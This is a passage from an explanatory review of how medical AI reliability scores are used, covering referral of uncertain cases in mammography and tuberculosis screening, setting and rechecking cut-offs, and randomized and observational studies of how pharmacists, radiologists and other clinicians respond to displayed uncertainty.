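| Tuberculosis, manufacturer 3 | 89.4%, 62.4% | 89.7%, 62.7% | 89.2%, 67.7% |
| Tuberculosis, manufacturer 5 | 89.4%, 62.4% | 92.8%, 69.1% | 91.8%, 71.7% |

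In the UK test of 25,856 women, CoDoC would have reduced human readings from 2.1 to 0.7 per woman, and recalls for further tests from 48 to 41 per 1,000 women. The very high sensitivity in the third row is less certain, because that test set contained only about 30 cancers.

CoDoC improved on three of the five tuberculosis models. The other two, from manufacturers 4 and 5, were clearly better than the radiologists, and CoDoC only gained specificity by losing some sensitivity. To find out whether any referral rule based on the model's output could have helped, Dvijotham and colleagues deliberately fitted CoDoC to the test cases and allowed it up to ten separate referral ranges. Even then, it barely improved on the two models. Referral can't help, whatever the cut-offs, unless radiologists do better than the model in some range of its outputs.

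A model that is worse than clinicians overall can still improve their results if it is better on the cases it keeps. Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022), in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, simulated this with German mammograms and software from Vara, the company that funded the study. They set one cut-off for confidently normal mammograms and another for confidently suspicious ones, and used a radiologist's original decision for the rest.

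The next table covers 2,793 cancers and 80,058 normal examinations from two screening sites that supplied no training data. Each setting lists the sensitivity used to choose the "normal" cut-off and the specificity used to choose the "suspicious" cut-off.

| Method | Sensitivity | Specificity | Examinations correctly set aside as normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 87.2% | 93.4% | None |
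| Software alone | 84.6% | 91.3% | 91.3% |
| Referral, 95% and 99% | 86.8% | 95.9% | 73.8% |
| Referral, 97% and 98% | 89.8% | 94.3% | 63.0% |
| Referral, 99% and 97% | 91.8% | 92.6% | 44.5% |

The software alone was worse than the radiologist on both measures, but with the middle referral setting it was better on both. Screening programmes face a trade-off between the other two settings, since one saves more reading and causes fewer false alarms, while the other finds more cancers.

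Leibig and colleagues assumed that radiologists would accept every confident result, including the wrong ones. They also counted only cancers that the original screening had found, so a cancer missed by both radiologists and the software doesn't appear in the results.

The Radiological Society of North America's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025) describes another retrospective simulation, which used a separate uncertainty score alongside the probability of cancer. The Dutch researchers set their cut-offs on half of 41,469 examinations and tested them on the other half. The software alone could read 38% of examinations while recall stayed at about 24 per 1,000 and cancer detection at nearly 7 per 1,000. Its ROC AUC was 0.96 for certain predictions and 0.87 for uncertain ones. Younger women with dense breasts were more likely to get an uncertain result, so radiologists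 would have read more of their mammograms.

Referral can also go from the clinician to the model. In the retrospective study *Optimizing AI-assisted decision-making in mammography screening*, radiologists marked the cases they were unsure about. Combining their decisions with the software's in those cases raised the ROC AUC from 0.83 to 0.88.

### Referral in working screening programmes

Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, followed 461,818 women at 12 German sites that used a later version of Vara's software. Two radiologists still read every mammogram, but those using the software saw a "normal" label on examinations it classified as clearly unsuspicious and received a warning if they dismissed one it classified as highly suspicious.

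After adjustment for differences between the groups, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.7 without it. Recall rates were similar, at 37.4 and 38.3 per 1,000. The study wasn't randomized. Radiologists decided for each examination whether to use the software, so some of the difference could reflect which examinations they chose.

The German results also suggest what would happen if nobody read the "normal" examinations. In the group with software support, 154,891 examinations had this label, and radiologists recalled 1,905 of these women and found cancer in 20. Leaving the examinations unread would have missed those 20 cancers, out of 1,679 in the group, and avoided 1,885 false alarms. Eisemann and colleagues estimate that cancer detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without the software, and recall 15.0% lower. These estimates are calculated,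 and they can't include cancers that both the software and the radiologists missed.

A prospective Spanish trial tested a workflow that left low-risk examinations unread. According to Allegretto, in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, the trial included 31,301 women, and two radiologists with software support read the remaining examinations. According to the trial's abstract, reproduced by the Institut national du cancer, radiologists' workload fell by 63.6% and cancer detection rose from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000. But recall increased by 14.8%, and the trial did not show that recall was no worse than with standard reading.

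Leaving examinations unread can't increase cancer detections or recalls, so both increases must have come from the examinations radiologists still read. The trial therefore measured the combined effect of software support and referral.

The strongest evidence comes from a Swedish randomized trial of 105,915 women. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* reports that one radiologist read the examinations the software rated low-risk and two read those it rated high-risk, which reduced reading work by 44%. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* reports that 1.55 per 1,000 women in the software group had cancers diagnosed between screenings. This rate was 12% lower than with standard double reading, though the difference could be chance. The result supports having one radiologist instead of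 two read low-risk examinations, but it doesn't show that these examinations can go unread. Here too, besides rating risk, the software helped radiologists find cancers.

### Setting the cut-off and checking it again

Researchers often choose cut-offs to meet a workload target. The systematic review *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* lists one study where the cut-off was chosen to exclude about half of all examinations, and another where it was set using data from elsewhere. Neither method compares the model's errors with those of the clinicians who would otherwise make the decision.

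A hospital can set its own cut-off as follows:

1. Collect recent, consecutive patients from the hospital, with the model's prediction and score, a clinician's independent decision and the confirmed diagnosis.
2. Agree on the costs of a missed disease, a false alarm and a review before looking at the results.
3. Compare the model's expected cost with the clinician's in each score band, separately for each predicted class.
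4. Choose the cut-off, then test it on patients who played no part in the choice.
5. Run the system without showing its results to clinicians, and check that it refers about as many patients as expected.

*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) shows why the last step is necessary. Kelly and colleagues ran Google's mammography software in the background at two London screening services, without affecting care. The cut-off here determined which women the software would recall. They had set it using data from about 2016, but the new mammograms dated from 2023 and 2024.

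| | Service 1 | Service 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Software's recall rate, original cut-off | 11.3% | 12.3% |
| First radiologist's recall rate, same period | 3.8% | 5.3% |
| Software's recall rate, new cut-off | 6.7% | 10.0% |
| First radiologist's recall rate, same period | 4.7% | 4.7% |

Kelly and colleagues changed the cut-off after about two weeks, aiming for the software to recall at most two percentage points more women than the first radiologist. Service 1 met this limit, but Service 2 still exceeded it by a wide margin.

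The software discriminated equally well on the old and new mammograms, with a ROC AUC of 0.98 on both. However, its scores had shifted relative to the cut-off, partly because of newer X-ray machines. In the older data, the software already recalled 10.9% of women imaged on a newer machine, compared with 6.3% of those imaged on its predecessor. A referral cut-off can fail in the same way, so a hospital should recheck it whenever the equipment, the software or the mix of patients changes.

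The share of patients referred is available immediately, so a hospital can monitor it every week. A sudden change is a warning, but error rates can also change while the share stays stable. Error rates take longer to measure because the hospital must wait for diagnoses and collect enough of them. Kelly and colleagues estimate that measuring sensitivity to within five percentage points requires 150 to 200 cancers found at screening, or about 10,000 to 15,000 examinations, for each group of women. Their eight-week deployment included 73 such cancers in total.

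If clinicians review only the referred predictions, a disease missed in an accepted one may go unnoticed until the patient develops symptoms. Clinicians should therefore also review a random sample of the accepted predictions, without knowing which cases were accepted. When errors are very rare, even a large sample will contain few of them. In the German study, a random 5% of the "normal" examinations in the software group would have been about 7,700 mammograms and contained about one of the 20 cancers that radiologists found. A screening programme would also need to link its records to later cancer diagnoses, and wait years for some of them.

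## What clinicians do when they see a score

A hospital can also leave every decision to clinicians and show them the reliability score next to the model's prediction. The hope is that they will trust the model when it is right and doubt it when it is wrong. For this to reduce misclassifications, four things must happen:

1. Clinicians notice the score.
2. They understand what it measures.
3. They rely more on the prediction when the score is high and less when it is low.
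4. Their final decisions become more accurate.

The fourth doesn't necessarily follow from the other three. As with referral, doubting a prediction helps only if the clinician's own judgement is better than the prediction for that patient.

### A randomized trial with pharmacists

One trial provides evidence on all four steps. In *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists’ Reaction Time and Decision-Making*, Lester, Rowell and colleagues (2025) asked 30 US pharmacists to check whether the pills in a photograph of a filled bottle matched a reference picture. Each pharmacist checked 100 bottles alone and 100 with advice from an image-recognition program. Half the pharmacists, chosen at random, saw only the advice, a tick or cross for each of the pill's imprint, colour, shape and groove. The other half also saw a histogram of the program's uncertainty. The program analysed each photograph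 50 times with random parts of its network switched off, then plotted the 50 resulting probabilities. A narrow green peak meant the results were consistent, and a wide, multicoloured spread meant they varied.

The pharmacists did notice the histogram. Tsai, Kim and colleagues (2025) tracked their eye movements by webcam in *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Helpfulness and Uncertainty on Cognitive Interactions with Pharmacists*. The pharmacists looked at the histogram first in only 5% of checks and last in 51%, typically for about a quarter of a second. They looked at the photograph of the filled bottle for a median of 0.92 seconds, slightly longer than the other group's 0.80.

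Understanding the histogram was harder. *The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists' Trust* (Kim, Marshall and colleagues, 2025) reports how much the pharmacists trusted the program after each check. When the program correctly rejected a wrong drug, trust rose among pharmacists who did not see the histogram and fell among those who did. The histogram was widely spread in 16 of these 22 checks. Kim and colleagues say the histogram showed the program's uncertainty about which drug was in the bottle, while the pharmacists needed to know only whether that drug was the prescribed one. A program can be uncertain which of two drugs is in the bottle and still be right that neither is the prescribed one.

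The researchers deliberately included many program errors, so the advice was wrong in 18 of the 100 checks. The next table shows the pharmacists' own errors, calculated from the percentages Lester and colleagues published.

| Program's advice | Checks per group | Errors without histogram | Errors with histogram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept a correct drug | 900 | 7 | 53 |
| Reject a wrong drug | 330 | 27 | 13 |
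| Accept a wrong drug | 30 | 7 | 5 |
| Reject a correct drug | 240 | 45 | 33 |
| All | 1,500 | 86 (6%) | 104 (7%) |

Pharmacists who saw the histogram let through fewer wrong drugs than those who didn't (18 versus 34), but they rejected more correct ones (86 versus 52) and made more errors in total. Balanced accuracy was almost the same, at 93.7% with the histogram and 93.0% without it. The histogram therefore seems to have made pharmacists more cautious without making them much better at telling right drugs from wrong ones. The caution may still be worthwhile, since a wrong drug can do far more harm than an unnecessary second check.

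Lester and colleagues conclude that the histogram protected pharmacists against bad advice to accept a wrong drug, because pharmacists resisted the advice in 25 of 30 decisions (83.3%) with the histogram and 23 of 30 (76.7%) without it. All of these decisions were about the same two bottles. Kim and colleagues indicate that the histogram showed high certainty for these two errors. Anyone who took it at face value would have had more reason to accept the wrong drug, so the two extra correct decisions are not evidence that the score worked as a warning.

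The group with the histogram was also faster, by 0.3 to 1.9 seconds depending on the type of advice. But the pharmacists in that group averaged about 36 years old, compared with about 43 in the other group. With only 15 people in each group, age could explain some of the difference. Trust was higher with the histogram at the end of the test, but average trust over the 100 checks did not differ significantly.

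### Higher trust and fewer overrides

Other studies measure trust but not whether clinicians make better decisions. *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis* (Duan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested a program that outlines infected areas on MRI scans. Nine physicians each assessed 30 scans. They saw only the outline for half the scans, and both the outline and a heat map of the program's uncertainty for the other half.

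| | Outline only | Outline and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Trust (1–5) | 3.2 | 3.8 |
| Rated quality of the outline (1–5) | 3.4 | 3.7 |
| Review time | 45.2 seconds | 38.6 seconds |

Duan and colleagues chose equal numbers of good, middling and poor outlines. A useful heat map should raise trust in the good ones and lower it in the poor ones, but they report only the average across all three groups. Physicians also rated the outlines more highly when they saw the map, although the map doesn't improve an outline. Shorter reviews could mean that physicians went straight to the doubtful areas, or that they checked less carefully. The study didn't measure whether they found the errors. The map highlighted the wrong area in four of five outlines with obvious failures, but this doesn't show how physicians responded to it.

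Trust can also fall while decisions improve. *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine*, a review by Ba Srada, Bawazir and colleagues (2026), describes a randomized experiment with 121 clinicians. The clinicians predicted strep throat better with AI displays than with the Centor score, a familiar clinical checklist. Yet their average trust was 4.95 for the Centor score and about 4.6 for two of the AI displays. They also ordered more confirmatory tests for negative cases, at a rate of 0.45 to 0.51 with these displays and 0.30 with the Centor score. The AI advice was always correct, so the experiment can't show how clinicians would have handled errors.

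An override is a clinician's decision to reject the system's advice. *Enhancing Clinician Trust in AI Diagnostics* (Yu, Gomez-Cabello and colleagues, 2025) reports that a new framework reduced the override rate from 87.64% to 33.29% on 6,689 cardiovascular cases from a Boston hospital. The override rate was 99.3% for diagnoses with 70–79% confidence, 48.1% at 80–89% and 1.7% at 90–99%.

But no clinician accepted or rejected any of these diagnoses. A language model, Qwen 2.5, suggested each diagnosis and rated its own confidence. The researchers counted an override whenever the following score was below a threshold:

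Score = a × confidence + b × similarity to the recorded diagnosis + c × length score

The weights and the threshold depended on the model's own rating of how clearly it had explained its reasoning. Yu and colleagues tuned these settings over several rounds and attribute the fall in overrides to the tuning. The low override rate at high confidence is also partly built in, because confidence is one of the terms in the score. At the middle explanation level, the weights are 0.6 for confidence, 0.3 for similarity to the recorded diagnosis and 0.1 for length, and the threshold is 0.65. A diagnosis with a rescaled confidence of 0.9, a similarity of only 0.1 and a suitable length scores 0.54 + 0.03 + 0.1 = 0.67, so the formula accepts it even though it barely resembles the recorded diagnosis. A clinic also couldn't calculate this score for a new patient, because there would be no recorded diagnosis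 to compare with.

Even if real clinicians overrode fewer predictions, they might not make fewer errors. Overriding a yes-or-no prediction corrects it if it was wrong, but creates an error if it was right.

| | Without a score | With a good score | With a misleading score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong predictions overridden | 15 | 10 | 3 |
| Right predictions overridden | 15 | 0 | 7 |
| Total overrides | 30 | 10 | 10 |
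| Final errors | 20 | 10 | 24 |

Overrides fall from 30 to 10 with either score, but errors halve with one and rise with the other. Because the override counts are the same, a study has to compare clinicians' final decisions with the true diagnoses to distinguish the two scores.

### Do clinicians rely on the right predictions?

In *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025) asked 28 US clinicians involved in breast cancer care to classify ultrasound images as healthy, benign or malignant. The clinicians did this first alone, then with a program's answer, and then with the program's probability for each class as well, shown as a percentage. Everyone went through these stages in the same order, so practice or tiredness could have affected the results.

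Clinicians trusted the answer less, agreed with it less and took longer to decide when the highest probability was below 90% than when they saw no probability. The drops were small, at 0.16 points for trust and 0.19 for agreement on a five-point scale. Probabilities of 90% or more made no significant difference to either rating, although the paper's abstract says they substantially increased trust.

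The abstract also says that high probabilities led to over-reliance and reduced accuracy, a claim that Yu and colleagues repeat, but the published figures make this doubtful. Accuracy was 1.5 percentage points lower with high probabilities (p = 0.020) and 8.7 points lower with low probabilities (p = 0.675). Oddly, the much smaller difference has the lower p-value. If the two p-values are swapped, the implied standard errors are almost equal, at 3.6 and 3.7 points, as they are for the study's other outcomes. The published p-values are therefore probably in the wrong rows, which would mean that only the drop at low probabilities is significant. The display may not have caused that drop, because images with low probabilities are probably harder for clinicians too.

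Clinicians sometimes accept wrong predictions even when they see a score. In *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026), five medical experts saw a program's classifications of blood cells, each with an uncertainty score. When the classification was wrong, they still agreed with it in 12 of 30 responses. Some of these wrong classifications had low uncertainty, which may have encouraged agreement. The experts didn't judge the same predictions without a score, so the study doesn't show whether the score made them more or less likely to agree.

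Other signs of trustworthiness can increase reliance on both right and wrong advice. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) tested 46 physicians, whose accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% when a language model helped them. When the model's advice came with a supporting citation, physicians who had been wrong adopted correct advice 77% of the time, up from 34%. But physicians who had been right resisted wrong advice only 35% of the time, down from 92%. On these figures, because the 57-point loss exceeds the 43-point gain, a citation reduces errors only if it accompanies helpful corrections at least 1.3 times as often as harmful ones. The same reasoning applies to a high reliability score, which can make a confident error more persuasive.

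Evidence from outside medicine suggests that people may respond only weakly to displayed confidence. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), an experiment on answering questions with AI help, found that the AI's confidence did not strongly predict whether people switched to its answer. However, it cites a 2020 study by Tschandl and colleagues as evidence that doctors diagnose more accurately when AI advice includes confidence scores. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people were slightly more confident in their decisions when the AI's certainty was high (about 5.9 on a seven-point scale) than when it was low (5.6). Explaining the uncertainty made no difference. Average confidence was 5.70 to 5.78 in all three groups, and the groups reported relying on the AI about equally.

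### Too much reliance and too little

How much a score could help also depends on how clinicians treat advice without one. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* found that dermatologists in an experiment adopted correct AI advice in only 139 of the 1,384 cases they had got wrong (10%). When they had been right and the advice was wrong, they kept their own answer in 487 of 569 cases (86%). They mostly erred by rejecting correct advice, so they needed a reason to trust the system more.

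In another experiment, radiologists trusted what they were told was AI advice too much. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes a study in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong rather than correct, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

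Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in a much smaller study, *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*. They asked 21 clinicians and trainees to review four children's records each, two of them with software that underlined possible signs of autism and suggested a diagnosis but showed no confidence score.

| | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Software's suggestion was correct | 20 of 32 (62.5%) |
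| Software's suggestion was wrong | 4 of 10 (40.0%) |
| All decisions with the software | 24 of 42 (57.1%) |
| All decisions without it | 28 of 42 (66.7%) |

Clinicians' accuracy differed between correct and wrong suggestions, and between working with and without the software, but neither difference was statistically significant. The wrong suggestions came from only two children's records, which may have been harder. On one of them, clinicians were right in two of six decisions with the software and three of six without it. When the software was wrong, trainees got all four of their decisions wrong, while fully trained clinicians got four of six right. Clinicians' average confidence was about the same whether the suggestion was correct or wrong, so they gave little sign of knowing when the software had misled them.

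Experience made a clearer difference in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a study of 20 breast-imaging residents. Advanced residents had about 91% lower odds of following a wrong estimate than beginners did. In the spinal tuberculosis study, the heat map raised trust most among residents, by 0.9 points, compared with 0.4 among the most senior physicians. If less experienced clinicians are the most likely to follow wrong advice, a display that raises their trust in all advice, whether right or wrong, could do harm.

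Many clinicians use AI mainly to confirm what they already think. Clinicians interviewed for *Exploring the Views of Dermatologists, General Practitioners, and Melanographers* described it as a "validator". In *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, 33 of 65 radiologists said they trusted the system when it agreed with them, and only two said they trusted it when it conflicted with their first impression. A high score is most useful when the model is right and the clinician is wrong, which is when these radiologists are least willing to believe the model.

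AI support that mostly confirms a clinician's view can raise confidence without improving decisions. When 16 clinicians used the system in *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026), their confidence rose significantly but their accuracy did not. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Proximal Early Caries Lesion Detection*, AI support made dentists more confident in both their correct and incorrect assessments of early tooth decay. Among students and general dentists, it also narrowed the difference in confidence between correct and incorrect assessments.

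Researchers often recommend confidence scores to reduce over-reliance on AI. *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* and *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* both recommend them after finding that wrong AI advice could cause clinicians to make mistakes. The endoscopy study did not test such scores, and the pathology study calls for a separate study of their effect on training.

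### Ways of showing the score

Some clinicians ask for information about uncertainty. One radiologist interviewed for *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* complained that "the software will never say that it doesn't know". The pharmacists' histogram also came from a request by pharmacists in earlier focus groups, who wanted to see the program's probabilities. After using it, one participant told Kim and colleagues that it might be too much for people less comfortable with statistics. Another said that just knowing there was uncertainty made them slow down.

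The table compares four displays for a patient with a score of 0.7, using the earlier example of 1,000 imaginary patients and 90 errors.

| Display | What the clinician sees | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage | "Reliability: 70%" | It suggests a 30% error rate, but the observed rate is 10% |
| Three bands, divided at 0.4 and 0.8 | "Medium reliability" | The band's overall error rate is 13%, but it is 20% in the lower half and 10% in the upper half |
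| Error count | "The model was wrong for 30 of 300 earlier patients with similar scores" | It takes longer to read and needs enough earlier patients |
| Warning only below 0.4 | Nothing | 66 of the 90 errors come without a warning |

None of the experiments above randomized clinicians among these four displays, so the choice rests mostly on reasoning. A percentage is safe only if the hospital has calibrated it against observed errors, and even then people may misjudge it. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) adjusted calibrated scores to account for how people perceive probabilities, which improved the decisions people made. But anyone who takes the adjusted number literally gets the wrong error rate.

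An error count avoids this problem because it is a record of what happened to earlier patients. It may also influence clinicians more. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* describes earlier research in which a model's stated and observed accuracy affected people's trust much more than its confidence in each prediction did. Like the error curve, the count should be separate for each predicted class.

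Warnings interrupt clinicians only occasionally, but clinicians may take the absence of a warning as approval. In the example, 7% of the 930 predictions without a warning are wrong, not much lower than the overall rate of 9%. *Just how sure are you?* (2026) proposes going further and hiding advice below a confidence threshold. This would prevent clinicians from following the least reliable predictions, but they would also lose any correct advice among them and would still see confident errors.

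The EU's AI Act will require the makers of high-risk systems, which include many medical ones, to design them so that users can interpret the output correctly, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, and override it. The instructions must also state the system's accuracy, which is measured across groups of patients. US law exempts some decision support software from regulation as a medical device if, among other conditions, clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations. A reliability score for each patient could help a developer meet these requirements, but these provisions don't require one.
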